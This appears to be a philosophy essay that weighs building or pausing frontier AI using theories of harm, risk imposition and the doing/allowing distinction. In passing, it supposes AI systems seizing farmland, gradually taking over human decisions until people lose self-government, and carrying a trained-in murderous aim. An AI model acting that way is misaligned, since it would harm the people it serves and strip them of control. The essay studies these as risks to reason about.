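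Two imaginary people illustrate the problem of lasting damage. Maya is born in 2060, decades after a company built an AI system that went wrong. The system has taken over much of the world's farmland, so she often goes hungry. Leo is also born in 2060, but under a permanent ban on frontier AI, and at fifty he gets a cancer that AI would have cured. Both have lives worth living, and neither would have existed if people had chosen the other option.

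### The counterfactual account

On the counterfactual account, which asks whether someone would have been better off without the act, the company that built the system did not harm Maya, because without it she would not have existed. Nor did the ban harm Leo. Critics who worry about the hungry children of 2060 and opponents of a ban who worry about that generation's cancer patients therefore face the same problem. (The account might give a different answer if the victims' lives were so bad that it would have been better for them never to have existed, provided that this comparison makes sense.)

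Later choices can still harm Maya and Leo. Once Maya is alive, a company that could switch the system off but keeps it running makes her worse off. Once Leo is alive, legislators who renew the ban leave him without a cure he could have had. But if nobody can switch off the system in 2060, Maya has no later choice to complain about. On this account, the builder then escapes blame because it built something nobody could stop, when that should count against the builder.

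Unruh has a sharper objection, which she calls Shuffle Policy. A government accompanies every policy affecting future people with harmless changes, such as moving national holidays or rescheduling popular television programmes. These changes affect when people have children, so the victims of the main policy would not otherwise have existed. On the counterfactual account, harm to future people would therefore never give the government a reason against anything it did. For example, if it polluted a river and also moved a holiday, it would not have harmed any of the future people who drank the water.

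A defender of the counterfactual account could reply that polluting the river and moving the holiday are two separate choices, because they lead to the illness and to the victims' existence in different ways. But this reply relies on how an act brings about a harm, which is the central idea of the causal account. Another reply is that the pollution is wrong even though it harms nobody, because it creates a less happy population than the alternative. That may be true, but it doesn't help a believer in the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which gives extra weight only to harm. MacAskill and Mogensen have the impression that the counterfactual account appeals mostly to consequentialists, who reject the Doctrine anyway.

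The account has trouble even with people who already exist. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, discusses a case in which Batman means to give Robin some golf clubs, tries them out and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not tried them, so the account implies that Robin suffers harm, though he has only missed out on a present. Similarly, it implies that a laboratory that declines to build AI harms patients alive today whom the AI would have saved. Anyone who holds both this account and the Doctrine needs a separate test, such as Foot's, to explain why the laboratory only allows their deaths.

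### The causal account

Gardner begins with a case she calls Technology, in which we have invented something useful that is perfectly safe for people now alive and for the next few generations. But it produces a chemical that we can store underground for only two hundred years. The chemical will then leak and give many people cancer, and these people will exist only because we used the technology.

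People who get cancer because of our choice could truthfully tell us that if we had chosen differently, they would not have got cancer, but they would never have lived either. Both their lives and their illnesses result from what we did, and the good of a life worth living outweighs the badness of cancer, so we can seem to have done them a favour.

Gardner replies that we caused their cancer but not their lives. When someone strikes a match, the striking causes the flame, while the oxygen in the room is only a condition of it, even though there would have been no flame without oxygen. Our use of the technology is likewise only a condition of these people's existence, whereas their parents caused it by having children.

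Other cases suggest that the distinction matters morally. If you have a child, that child will one day die, and would not have died if you had never had children. But this doesn't count against having the child in anything like the way that the child's death would count against stabbing them. Gardner explains the difference by saying that stabbing the child would cause the death and having the child does not. She leaves it to others to say what makes something a cause, so her view depends on whether someone can supply a theory of causation that distinguishes such cases in the way she needs.

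She adds that the benefits of a harmful act can sometimes justify it, but only if the act causes them. A man who survives a Nazi concentration camp may grow stronger and wiser, but this does nothing to justify what the Nazis did, because his own resilience caused the growth.

The company has therefore harmed Maya, and it cannot defend itself by saying that she owes it her existence. It can cite any diseases its system has cured her of, because it caused those benefits, but it must still show that they are large enough. If her generation responds to the disaster by building a kinder society, the company cannot take credit for that. The case would be harder if the AI system had treated her parents' infertility. The system would then be closer to a cause of her existence, and the company might count her life as a benefit. Even so, Gardner accepts a version of the harm-benefit asymmetry, so a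 benefit only somewhat greater than the harm would not be enough.

Leo's cancer is a harm too, but the people who paused did not cause it. Gardner treats allowing harm as failing to benefit someone, so the reason to prevent Leo's cancer is weaker than the reason not to make Maya hungry.

A puzzle about Gardner's definition of harm makes this less secure. In *A Defense of the Harm-Based Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, Gardner says that a state is a harm for someone if that person would have been better off in some respect had they existed without it. The comparison is with the same person without the harm, not with a world without the act that caused it. This seems right for illness. When we ask how bad cystic fibrosis is for a patient, we imagine her breathing easily, not her parents having a different child. But a person would also be better off in some respect if she could move objects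 with her mind, so the definition implies that being unable to do so is a harm for her.

She accepts this, but says that such harms hardly matter because they are so inevitable. In her sense, a harm is more inevitable the more different the world would have had to be for it not to occur, and the more inevitable it is, the weaker the reason against causing it. The world would have to be very different for people to have telekinetic powers, so the harm of lacking them is highly inevitable.

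On this definition, lacking AI's cures is also a harm to Leo, and a government that banned AI might have caused it. As long as nobody knows how to find the cures, the harm is highly inevitable and the reason against causing it is weak. But if a finished system already existed and was just not being used, very little would have to change for Leo to get his treatment. On Gardner's account, the argument against a ban therefore gets stronger as the cures get closer.

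The same principle leaves the reason against harming Maya strong, though it can weaken such reasons in other cases. Gardner compares Alice, who takes a drug in pregnancy that gives her son poor health, with Barbara, who deliberately selects an embryo with a gene for equally poor health. Most people she asks think that Barbara wrongs her son, but less than Alice wrongs hers. Gardner thinks this is because Barbara's son carries the illness in his genes, so the world would have had to be very different for him to be healthy. Maya would have had enough to eat if engineers had managed to switch the system off just after she was born, which is a fairly small change.

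### Non-comparative accounts

Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman think that some states are harms regardless of how things might otherwise have gone. According to Harman, an event harms someone if it causes pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. According to Rabenberg's summary in *Harm*, Shiffrin thinks a harm is a condition so foreign to someone that there is a substantial clash or a severe gulf between it and their will.

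Maya's hunger and Leo's cancer are harms on both views, even though neither of them would otherwise have existed. The company's system caused Maya's hunger, but the pause did not cause Leo's cancer, so the people who paused at most allowed it.

Gardner objects with the case of a surgeon who gives a blind man dim vision. Dim vision seems to be a bad state, and the surgeon caused it, so she seems to have harmed him. By the same reasoning, an AI system that turned fatal cancers into manageable illnesses would harm every patient it saved. Harman answers by distinguishing particular bad states from general ones, and holds that causing a general bad state is enough for harming. Presumably the man's dim vision is only a particular bad state, because his sight in general has improved. Gardner complains that we have no way to tell the two kinds of state apart. That seems too strong for clear cases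 like the surgeon's, but the difficulty would be real if an AI system improved people's health while making them idle and dependent.

Shiffrin's account has trouble with victims who do not mind their condition. As Gardner points out, a dog with cancer has no concept of cancer and so no will to be free of it, but the cancer still harms the dog. Suppose AI systems gradually take over all important decisions, and a century later people are happy with this because they have never known anything else. Their condition does not clash with their will, so Shiffrin's account may imply that they suffer no harm, even if the systems taught them to be happy with it. Harman's list doesn't include the loss of self-government either, though she does not claim the list is complete. These accounts therefore give more support to a critic who fears famine than to one who fears a comfortable loss of control.

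### The hybrid account

The hybrid account comes from Unruh, who thinks non-comparative accounts miss some obvious harms. A brilliant professor who takes a drug that lowers her IQ by a few points is still very intelligent and not badly off, but she has surely suffered harm. Comparing people with their own past explains her case, but not that of a child born with a painful condition, who has never been better off. Unruh therefore holds that someone suffers harm if they are badly off or if they have less well-being than they had before.

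Merely missing a benefit is not a harm on this account. If Ann prevents Bob from buying a lottery ticket that would have won, Bob suffers no harm, though Ann may still have wronged him. If Bob is in pain and Ann stops an ambulance on its way to him, he does suffer harm, because he is badly off.

On the hybrid account, Maya and Leo both suffer harm, since hunger and cancer make people badly off. But Leo may have a healthy sister who dies peacefully at 85. If Bostrom's model is right about what AI could do for medicine, she might have had a life expectancy of about 1,400 years in a world with superintelligence. She has lost nothing she had and is not badly off, so she suffers no harm. Much of what Bostrom expects from AI is longer life for healthy people. On this account, withholding it from people not yet born fails to benefit them but does not allow them to suffer harm.

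Builders can use the account as a similar excuse. Suppose AI damages the world so that people live comfortably but much less well than they could have. On this account, the damage harms people who are alive when it happens, because they lose well-being, but not their grandchildren, who never knew anything better. It seems odd that a disaster could stop harming people just by lasting long enough. Unruh accepts that a worse starting point in life does not in itself harm future people. She thinks that if we owe them a better one, this is a duty of beneficence or justice.

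She could add that people who cannot govern themselves are badly off even if they are comfortable. Her account allows this because she wants it to work with any theory of what makes a life go well. For the same reason, we cannot tell from her account alone whether a loss of control that leaves people comfortable harms anyone born after it.

The account also has unclear implications for patients who are alive when a government bans AI. In another of Unruh's cases, Cleo gives Dora a potion that would make her a better athlete, and Eric gives her a second potion that stops the first from working. Unruh thinks Dora suffers harm only if the prospect of greater ability had already made her life better. A patient with good reason to expect a cure from AI is in a similar position when the government bans AI.

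Three critics, led by Erik Carlson, object that the hybrid account cannot explain why death is a harm. Someone who has died is not badly off, or worse off than before, because they no longer have any level of well-being. Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, offers three replies:

- Death is not strictly a harm. It prevents the benefits of a longer life, and killing someone is still a grave wrong because it violates their right to life.
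- Death is a harm because someone who is about to die has lost the prospect of a longer life, and this already makes their life worse than it was.
- Death belongs on a list of things that are bad in themselves, as Harman thinks.

The first reply would make the Doctrine hard to apply to AI. If death is not a harm, the Doctrine does not apply to people killed by an AI system or to people who die of disease during a pause. It would not even explain why Bob may not push the boulder at Victor. The second reply is a problem for supporters of a ban, because if losing a prospect is a harm, a ban may harm patients who had a real prospect of a cure. The third reply avoids both problems. It makes the account less unified, but that seems a minor drawback when judging what an AI company may do.

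### Extinction

Human extinction would involve a process, in which the last people die, and then a state in which no people exist. The process could be horrifying, and it would kill everyone alive at the time. If it happened soon, nearly all of those people would be alive today, so a company that caused it would be doing harm to about eight billion existing people, on any account that treats death as a harm.

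There is nobody for the state to harm. The counterfactual account requires a person who is worse off, and no such person exists. Gardner's account compares two ways in which the same person might exist, so here it has nothing to compare. The non-comparative and hybrid accounts imply no harm either, because someone who never exists is not in a bad state and has not lost any well-being. If everyone freely decided to have no children, humanity would come to an end, but it is hard to see whom the decision would harm, except perhaps the last few people, who would grow old with nobody to look after them.

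Many philosophers think that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent future happy lives, scientific discoveries and music. They may be right, but if this loss harms no one, the Doctrine gives it no extra weight, and a critic of AI has to argue for its importance on other grounds. The same is true for enthusiasts who say that AI would allow trillions of people to live among the stars, because a pause that prevented those people from existing would not harm any of them.

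The accounts can therefore make lasting damage look worse than extinction. Suppose extinction would kill eight billion people, while lasting damage would spare everyone now alive but impoverish the 130 million children born each year for the next two centuries. The damage would harm 26 billion people, more than three times as many. It would be absurd for a company to choose the system that would cause extinction just because it would harm fewer people. Part of the reason is that death takes more from each person than poverty does. But if the poverty lasted long enough, its total harm would exceed that of the deaths. Anyone who still thought extinction worse would have to give some weight to the future it prevents.

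### How far the asymmetry reaches

Whether the Doctrine counts against building for the sake of future people depends on the account of harm.

| Account | Building and Maya | A pause and Leo | Whom the asymmetry covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | No harm, unless someone later keeps the system running when they could stop it | No harm, unless someone later renews the pause when he could get a cure | People alive now and the few who will exist either way |
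| Causal | The builder does harm | Those who pause fail to benefit him, though a ban might do harm if cures are close | People alive now and future people |
| Non-comparative | The builder does harm | Those who pause at most allow harm | People alive now and future people, but perhaps not those who are content with a loss of control |
| Hybrid | The builder does harm | Those who pause at most allow harm | People alive now and future people, but not those who only miss out on something better |

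The asymmetry between doing and allowing harm does not apply to people who never exist, since neither option harms them. On the hybrid account, it also does not apply to people born into comfortable lives, even if AI has left their world poorer than it might have been or a ban has limited their lives to 85 years.

A critic of AI can avoid these disputes by appealing only to harm to people alive now, because every account allows that building AI might harm them. This case is narrower but not weak, since building AI could kill eight billion people. Bostrom also counts only people who already exist, so the critic can answer him without disputing that premise.

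It is unclear whether a pause allows Leo's cancer. Unruh holds that people allow a harm only if they could have prevented it, and building AI decades earlier would have prevented Leo's existence rather than cured him. On this test, those who chose the pause did not allow his cancer, though legislators who renew the ban during his lifetime may do so. But Unruh also thinks that if we could prevent a future catastrophe and fail to, we clearly seem to allow harm, even if preventing it would change who exists. These two views are hard to reconcile without further explanation, and she says the topic needs more attention. Until someone provides that explanation, opponents of a pause have a stronger case when they appeal to patients who are already alive.

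Critics of AI have a similar difficulty with Maya. Even if the company has harmed her, it has not made her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and Woollard thinks this makes harm much easier to justify. Unruh concludes from her own view that when a choice affects who will exist, the duty to help people alive today can outweigh the duty not to harm future people. A legislator choosing between today's patients and Maya therefore cannot assume that Maya's claim is stronger just because the company would be doing the harm.

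## Moving from certain harm to a risk of harm

In most of the cases so far, someone is certain to be harmed. For example, when Bob pushes the boulder, it kills Victor. But nobody knows whether a frontier AI system will cause a catastrophe, so a company deciding whether to build one does not know whether it would be doing harm.

Unruh extends the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing to choices that risk harm, using two cases. In the first, someone pushes a boulder down a hill. It will roll left and kill a person with probability *p*, and otherwise it will roll right and hit nobody. In the second, the boulder is already rolling, with the same chance of going left, and someone who could stop it does nothing. Pushing the boulder seems harder to justify than failing to stop it, whatever the value of *p*. Unruh concludes that there is a stronger reason against conduct that may do harm than against conduct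 that is equally likely to allow the same harm. If *p* is 1, this is the ordinary Doctrine.

Her principle covers only cases where doing harm and allowing harm are equally likely. Suppose building carries a 5% chance of doing harm, while pausing carries a 50% chance of allowing many people to die of diseases that AI would have cured. To compare these, we also need to know how quickly the reason against doing harm weakens as the harm becomes less likely.

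### Taking an expectation

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar distinguishes what is permissible given all the facts from what is permissible given the agent's information. Suppose firefighters burn some scrub to prevent a larger fire, and the wind unexpectedly changes and blows the flames into a town. Given all the facts, they should not have started the fire, but they may have acted permissibly given the forecast they had. We can likewise judge an AI company by the evidence it had, however its system turns out.

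MacAskill and Mogensen adopt Lazar's method for making such judgements. The agent ranks the possible outcomes by how strongly moral reasons favour them. The description of an outcome includes how it came about, so killing one person to save five ranks below letting the five die, even though it results in fewer deaths. The agent then gives each outcome a number, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results for each act. The agent has most reason to do the act with the highest total.

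Suppose, for illustration, that killing someone is ten times as bad as letting someone die. You can save a life by pushing a boulder that has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a bystander. That risk is as bad as allowing 0.01 deaths, so you may push. If the chance is one in five, the risk is as bad as allowing two deaths, and you may not. The verdict changes at one in ten, where the risk is as bad as allowing one death.

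Lazar points out that the numbers only measure how strongly reasons support an outcome, and these can include reasons against killing, so the method need not be consequentialist. He rejects the most common argument for maximising an expected total, that it brings the best results in the long run. Believers in the Doctrine do not think that good long-run results justify every means. The argument also would not apply to extinction, because there would be no long run in which to recover from a loss.

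Lazar (2019), in *Deontological Decision Theory and the Grounds of Subjective Permissibility*, distinguishes two things we might discount by their probability. We could discount verdicts about whether an act is wrong, and choose the act with the least expected wrongness, or we could discount the reasons behind those verdicts. This choice could decide whether a company should build frontier AI. If declining to build is never wrong, it has no expected wrongness, so discounting verdicts would always favour declining, however many cures the company gave up. If we discounted reasons instead, those cures would count in favour of building.

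### A fixed threshold

Some philosophers think doing harm is never permissible. Forbidding every act that might do harm would also forbid driving a car, so some of them apply the prohibition only when the harm is likely enough.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue against a single threshold with a case they call Button. Pressing a button will bring you a modest benefit but might kill someone. The chance is just below the threshold, so you are about to press it. Then you learn that the button might kill a million people, with the same probability. Clearly you should think again, yet a fixed threshold gives you no reason to. So even if an AI company ignores one-in-1,000 risks of losing a customer's files, it cannot ignore a one-in-1,000 risk of extinction.

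Unruh adds that a threshold cannot explain why it is wrong to make an existing danger worse. If a pedestrian on an icy road already faces more risk than the threshold allows, a driver who speeds up does not push her risk over the threshold. But he still acts wrongly, and a company might too if it added to a risk of extinction that its rivals had already made intolerable.

MacAskill and Mogensen think that the probability of harm we should tolerate depends on how bad the harm would be, and Lazar's method already allows for this. That solves the problem in Button but not in the driver's case, because speeding up makes the harm to the pedestrian more likely but no worse. Unruh solves the driver's case by holding that the reason against an act is stronger the more likely the act is to do harm, so any increase in the danger counts against speeding up.

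### Imposing a risk as a wrong in itself

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done something wrong. One explanation is that he might have killed someone. Another, which Unruh attributes to John Oberdiek among others, is that imposing a risk can itself count as a harm, even if nothing comes of it. On that view, a company that risked human extinction would have harmed about eight billion people even if extinction never happened. Some critics would add that the company never had these people's consent and could not get it from future people.

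Both explanations give the company a reason not to build. They differ mainly over what it may owe people afterwards. If the risk was itself a harm, the company may owe them an apology or compensation even if its system worked perfectly. But counting the risk as a harm does not tell us how serious the harm is, so we still have to ask how likely the catastrophe was.

Contractualists, who ask whether an act is justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about how to treat risk. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, argues that what we owe to the victims of risky but very beneficial activities depends on which version of contractualism we accept. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, defends a version that discounts complaints about a risk only by the objective probability of harm. If training has already given an AI system a murderous aim, for example, the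 objective chance of disaster may be close to 100%, even if the company's evidence suggests 5%. The victims' complaint would then be discounted very little, although the company could not have known.

### When everyone's prospects improve

Builders can argue that building improves everybody's prospects, so nobody has grounds to object. This is a better defence than pointing out that disaster is unlikely. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a precise version, on which an act is justifiable if, in expectation, it is at least as good for each person as every alternative and better for at least one person.

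Bostrom's figures seem to support the builders, since in his simplest model even a large risk of extinction would be worth taking for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. But the defence requires building to be at least as good for each person as *every* alternative, including a short pause.

Suppose again that a two-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. If companies build now, a healthy 20-year-old can expect 95% of 1,400 years, which is 1,330. If they wait, she can expect about 96%, or 1,344, since the two extra years roughly make up for her small chance of dying during the pause. A man with a year to live can also expect 1,330 years if companies build now, but only one if they wait. So neither choice is best for everyone. Builders can use the defence more easily against a permanent ban, which on these figures is worse for both of them than building.

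Even if building now were best for everyone, that might not justify the risk of harm. Kamm imagines a town deciding whether to buy an ambulance that runs someone over whenever doing so would save more people on board. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so buying the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still reject buying it, and conclude that better prospects for everyone do not cancel the reason against doing harm.

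Unruh agrees about the ambulance but draws a narrower conclusion. She thinks the reason against doing harm applies to each kind of harm separately, even if the agent makes up for it with some other benefit. The ambulance makes people more likely to die under its wheels and compensates them with better medical care. Similarly, a company whose product raised the risk of one cancer and lowered the risk of another would still expose its customers to the added risk of the first. By contrast, Unruh sees no objection to a town buying an ordinary extra ambulance and training its drivers better, so that nobody is more likely to be hit by an ambulance than before.

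Frontier AI seems more like Kamm's ambulance, since it would expose people to a new way of dying and compensate them with cures. But another of Unruh's cases supports building it. During an epidemic, an officer has enough vaccine for everyone, but some vials are contaminated and will cause the disease, and she has no time to test them. It seems permissible for her to order a mass vaccination, even though she knows that some people who would otherwise have stayed healthy will fall ill.

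The vaccine causes the same disease it prevents, whereas the ambulance does not prevent people from being run over. Whether AI is more like the vaccine therefore depends on how finely we divide harms. If the harm is death, AI may both cause and prevent it, but if the harm is being killed by a machine, AI only causes it. Unruh's treatment of the ambulance suggests the finer division, but she gives no general rule. AI also differs from the vaccine in a way that holds however we divide harms, because most people survive a bad batch of vaccine and many of them owe their health to the programme, whereas nobody is left to benefit if AI causes extinction.

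### Prospects for people who would not otherwise exist

The defence has a further problem when we apply it to future people. An act improves someone's prospects only if it gives them better prospects than they would otherwise have had. Maya goes hungry in 2060 because of a system built decades earlier. We can estimate the chance that someone in her position goes hungry, but we can't compare it with her chance under a pause, because she would not have existed without the system.

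A builder might reply that we should compare positions rather than people. If a child born in 2060 can expect a better life with AI than without it, then building improves the prospects of "the children of 2060", whoever they turn out to be. But the children born if companies build AI would be different people from those born under a pause. They would exist only because companies built AI, so none of them would be better off than they would have been under a pause. The comparison may show that building leads to a better future, but we can't use it to justify building to each person on the grounds that they gain from it.

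In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker favours building and sees the same difficulty. He believes everyone alive today would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. But he admits it makes little sense to offer this bargain to people who would exist only without advanced AI, because taking it would mean they never lived. He concludes that we should attend to the preferences of people alive now.

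If builders say that they cannot harm Maya because she would not otherwise have existed, then they cannot improve her prospects either. If they accept the causal account of harm, they can harm her, but they still cannot defend the risk to her by saying that they improve her prospects. They would have to justify it in some other way.

### Offsetting a risk

Companies that build dangerous systems often do safety research as well. They might hope that the research cancels the risk, much as people who fly hope to cancel their emissions by planting trees.

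Unruh uses such cases to decide between two readings of the Doctrine. On the time-neutral view, agents should minimise the harm they do over all their choices. On the time-relative view, they should not do harm now, whatever they have done or will do at other times. The two views conflict in the case of the poisoner who can reach her two victims in time only by running over a stranger. On the time-neutral view, it seems she should run him over, because she would then have killed one person instead of two.

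Unruh argues against the time-neutral view with the example of Clara, whose phone app tracks every risk she imposes. When Clara wants to drive home after drinking, she presses a button and the app reduces the harm she is likely to do elsewhere, for instance by buying more fair-trade products. Her total expected harm stays the same, so the time-neutral view gives her no reason not to drive, even though these reductions do nothing to protect the pedestrians she endangers.

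Unruh argues against the time-relative view with the case of Anna, whose factory releases extra toxic waste into a river while her new purification plant removes an equal amount. Nobody downstream is in more danger at any moment. The time-relative view still implies that Anna has a reason not to release the waste, because it applies to that choice on its own. Unruh thinks this restricts Anna without benefiting anyone.

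She proposes instead that an agent has a reason against any behaviour that makes her more likely to do a particular harm to a particular person. Anna's behaviour does not make this more likely, but Clara's does. Anna's would too if she purified only one side of the river, or cleaned the air instead of the water. So a company that adds a dangerous ability to its model, along with a filter that fully blocks it, is like Anna, while a company that releases the ability unfiltered and makes the model's medical advice more accurate is like Clara.

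Unruh is less sure about a case in which someone adds poison to a drink that is already poisoned, and then adds a substance that protects the heart in a different way. The drinker is in no more danger than before, but the new poison is still there. Unruh is inclined to say that adding the protective substance compensates the drinker for a harm rather than avoiding it.

### A laboratory that removes more risk than it adds

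Suppose rival companies' systems carry a 10% risk of human extinction. A laboratory builds its own system, which adds 2 percentage points. The laboratory's safety research, which the rivals use, removes 3 points from the risk they create. The total risk falls from 10% to 9%.

Unruh discusses only risks that the agent imposes herself, and notes that preventing a risk that somebody else imposes is a different matter. Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when pairing a risky act with one that reduces risk makes the whole course of conduct permissible. Berkey (2024), in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, explains their answer with a boat trip that releases enough toxin into a river to cause one expected death from cancer downstream. The trip seems permissible if the boater also removes the same amount of toxin, unless the people downstream had already paid him to remove it. Barry and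 Cullity think it is also wrong for him to pay a neighbour to cancel an equally polluting trip and then go boating himself.

They conclude that the boater's conduct must not impose excessive risk by any of several comparisons. Three of them give these results for the laboratory:

| What we compare the outcome with | Risk in the comparison | Actual risk | Added by the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
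| The laboratory neither builds nor does the research | 10% | 9% | −1 point |
| The laboratory does the research, which it already owed to people, but does not build | 7% | 9% | +2 points |
| The laboratory does neither, and its rivals never create the 3 points of risk that it would have removed | 7% | 9% | +2 points |

The second comparison applies only if the laboratory had a separate obligation to do the research, for instance because a government had paid for it. Under the third, the laboratory gets no credit for stopping other people's wrongdoing.

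Berkey thinks the third comparison is too strict. Suppose the boater could remove his own toxin for $100, or pay his neighbour $100 to stay at home. If he may go boating after removing the toxin, it is hard to see why he may not go after paying the neighbour. But if nobody can remove the toxin, nobody may go boating. If the boater went anyway, he would be using his neighbour's bad intentions as an excuse to do the same thing.

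A laboratory that could make its own system safe at a reasonable cost is in a better position than one that could not. If nobody knows how to make such systems safe, a laboratory that builds one is using its rivals' recklessness as an excuse. It could answer that it has to build the system to do safety research, so building also protects the people at risk, whereas the boat trip benefits only the boater. This answer fails if the laboratory could have done the same research without building, because the total risk would have been 7% if it had not built.

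Before anyone knows the outcome, the laboratory has created a risk that it will do harm and reduced the risk that others will. With eight billion people alive, it is responsible for 160 million expected deaths and prevents 240 million. If its own system causes extinction, the laboratory has done harm, and its research does not change that. If a rival's system causes extinction, the laboratory has not done that harm and had made it less likely. If neither happens, the laboratory has killed nobody and may have prevented extinction.

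On Unruh's proposal, the laboratory has a reason not to build even if building lowers the total risk, because building raises the chance that the laboratory itself will kill people from zero to 2%. But that reason is weaker than usual if the combined conduct leaves people safer, since harm is easier to justify when it does not make its victims worse off. How much weaker it has to be depends on the weight we give to doing harm.

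The order of events matters when it changes the danger people face. If the laboratory launches its system three years before its research is ready, people live with a 12% risk in the meantime, and later research cannot help anyone who has already died. If the research comes first, the risk falls to 7% and then rises to 9% at the launch. The laboratory's earlier good work does not permit it to raise the risk, just as a doctor who has saved three patients may not kill two. But Unruh thinks the order that matters is the order in which acts take effect, not the order in which the agent performs them. If the system and the research take effect together, it makes no difference which one the engineers finished first.

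### What level of risk is tolerable

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) asks us to imagine riding in a taxi with our two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

Häggström compares this to OpenAI's then-upcoming decision on whether to release GPT-5. He mentions three differences: nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from AI, far more is at stake, and the taxi driver at least asks his passengers. He thinks all three are reasons for an AI company to be even more careful than the driver.

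The second difference is less clear than Häggström suggests, because the possible benefits are greater too. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, taking a 1% risk might be reasonable. His comparison is a good objection to a company releasing a slightly better chatbot, but it does not answer Bostrom, who thinks that everyone is in the position of the passenger having the heart attack.

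Häggström does not ask for zero risk, and he would not worry about a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of catastrophe, which he thinks is less than the chance that he sets one off by crossing a street. A one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he does not rule out accepting such a risk on that basis alone, because philosophers disagree about how to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has put his limit at 2% for AI development as a whole. Häggström gives no figure for his own limit but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

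He also warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each new model. If every release carried a separate 2% risk of extinction, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 of them. Unruh mentions a similar objection by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, who point out that a threshold can permit each of several acts while forbidding the combination.

### The comparison with driving

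Decker replies that anyone who opposes AI because it might kill people is a hypocrite. We risk running someone over on the way to work or giving someone the flu, he argues, yet we do not think we must stay at home. He adds that critics who argue about how large a risk is acceptable have become consequentialists.

That last point is mistaken, because Lazar's method uses probabilities and still counts killing as worse than letting die. Believers in the Doctrine can therefore accept a small risk and reject a large one without treating doing harm and allowing harm as equally bad.

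They can also explain why driving is usually permissible. Unruh argues that a ban on every risky activity would leave people with hardly any control over their own bodies and belongings, so we may impose a risk if it is small enough and giving up the activity would be a serious burden. For example, we may use a gas cooker but not drop stones from a balcony for fun. A company that had to give up frontier AI would lose a lot of money, but its staff could still cook, drive and write other software.

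The risks also differ in how many people could die. According to the figures MacAskill and Mogensen cite, an average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal. The chance of being in a fatal accident is therefore roughly 1% over a lifetime of driving. A 1% risk of extinction has about the same probability, but extinction would kill eight billion people instead of one or two. As in Button, the same probability does not make the two risks equally acceptable.

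### Counting one side as certain

Building and pausing both have uncertain consequences, but people who compare them often treat the harm from pausing as certain. Decker writes that we are all going to die without advanced AI, while building it "simply raises the possibility that people may die". People will go on dying during a pause, but the pause is responsible only for the deaths that AI would have prevented. Nobody knows how many those would be, because AI's cures might not work, or might take decades to reach patients, or ordinary medicine might find them anyway.

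This mistake can reverse the conclusion about whether to pause. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 124 million people would die during a two-year pause. If AI were certain to save them all, the pause would lead to more deaths than the 80 million it would be expected to prevent by cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If there were only a 50% chance that AI would save them, the pause would lead to 62 million expected deaths, fewer than it would be expected to prevent. Pausing would then be better even if doing harm counted no more than allowing it.

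Critics of AI make the opposite mistake when they assume that a pause would make AI safer. The two years might go to waste, or a less careful rival might use them to catch up. If the pause had only a 50% chance of reducing the risk at all, it would be expected to save 40 million lives rather than 80 million, and building would again have the better expected outcome.

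## Checking that the test does not forbid everything

The answers so far amount to a test that gives extra weight to the harm people do, even when the victims are far away and the harm is only a risk. Before using it to judge AI, we should try it on something nobody thinks is wrong, such as driving to the supermarket for milk. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who accepts both the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing and the harm-benefit asymmetry has to condemn the drive and nearly everything else people do. They call this the Paralysis Argument.

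### From a pint of milk to thousands of deaths

The argument has five premises:

1. Almost everything we do changes who will exist, and so leads to deaths and rescues that we cannot foresee.
2. If we act, we do the harm that comes about in this way. If we stay still, we only allow whatever harm happens instead.
3. We have no more reason to expect unforeseeable harm from acting than from staying still, and the same is true of unforeseeable benefits.
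4. The Doctrine and the harm-benefit asymmetry are both true.
5. The unforeseeable effects of an act matter far more in total than the foreseeable ones.

It follows that we should do as little as possible.

Suppose you drive to the supermarket and briefly hold up another driver. He conceives a child that evening slightly later than he otherwise would have, so a different child is born. When she grows up and drives, she may kill a cyclist who would otherwise have reached old age, or she may brake in time when the person who would have been born instead of her would have hit someone. Her own children will affect who lives and dies in the same way. MacAskill and Mogensen think your actions could eventually cause, and also prevent, thousands or even millions of fatal accidents.

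They use an imaginary case, the Dice of Fortuna, to argue that the rescues do not make up for the deaths. A sealed box contains a pair of dice with an unknown number of sides. If you shake the box to roll them, you get a dollar. A score below the average saves someone's life, and any other score kills someone. Believers in the Doctrine should surely leave the box alone. If killing is ten times as bad as letting someone die, a 50% chance of killing someone is as bad as allowing five deaths, while a 50% chance of saving a life makes up for only half a death. Driving to the supermarket for milk is much like rolling the dice many times, with the milk as the reward instead of the dollar.

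The rescues favour neither going out nor staying at home. They will happen either way, and you have no reason to expect more of them if you go out. As the case of the single vial of medicine showed, it is also no better to benefit people yourself than to let them benefit. But the deaths favour staying at home, because then you only allow them.

The same would be true of a good deed. If you pull a child out of a river, you become indirectly responsible for everything the child later does and for all the child's descendants, so the unforeseeable effects are even larger than those of buying milk.

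MacAskill and Mogensen consider the conclusion that everyone should stay at home absurd, and a good reason to reject the pair of principles that leads to it. They do mention the Jain ideal of sitting motionless until one starves, so as to harm no living thing. Even sealing yourself in a bomb shelter would not avoid the problem, because you would first have to go out and stock it.

### A problem for building and pausing alike

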